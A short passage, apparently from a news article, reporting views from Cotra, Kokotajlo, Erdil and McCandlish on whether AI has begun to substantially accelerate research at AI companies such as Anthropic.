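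Cotra now works at METR, though she describes the investigation as her colleagues'. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. In Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario, there is a stage when AI doubles the productivity of AI companies' researchers. That stage may now have arrived, though later than he imagined. Erdil would have changed his mind only at the next stage, when AI does nearly all of the research, and according to McCandlish, Anthropic hasn't reached it yet.
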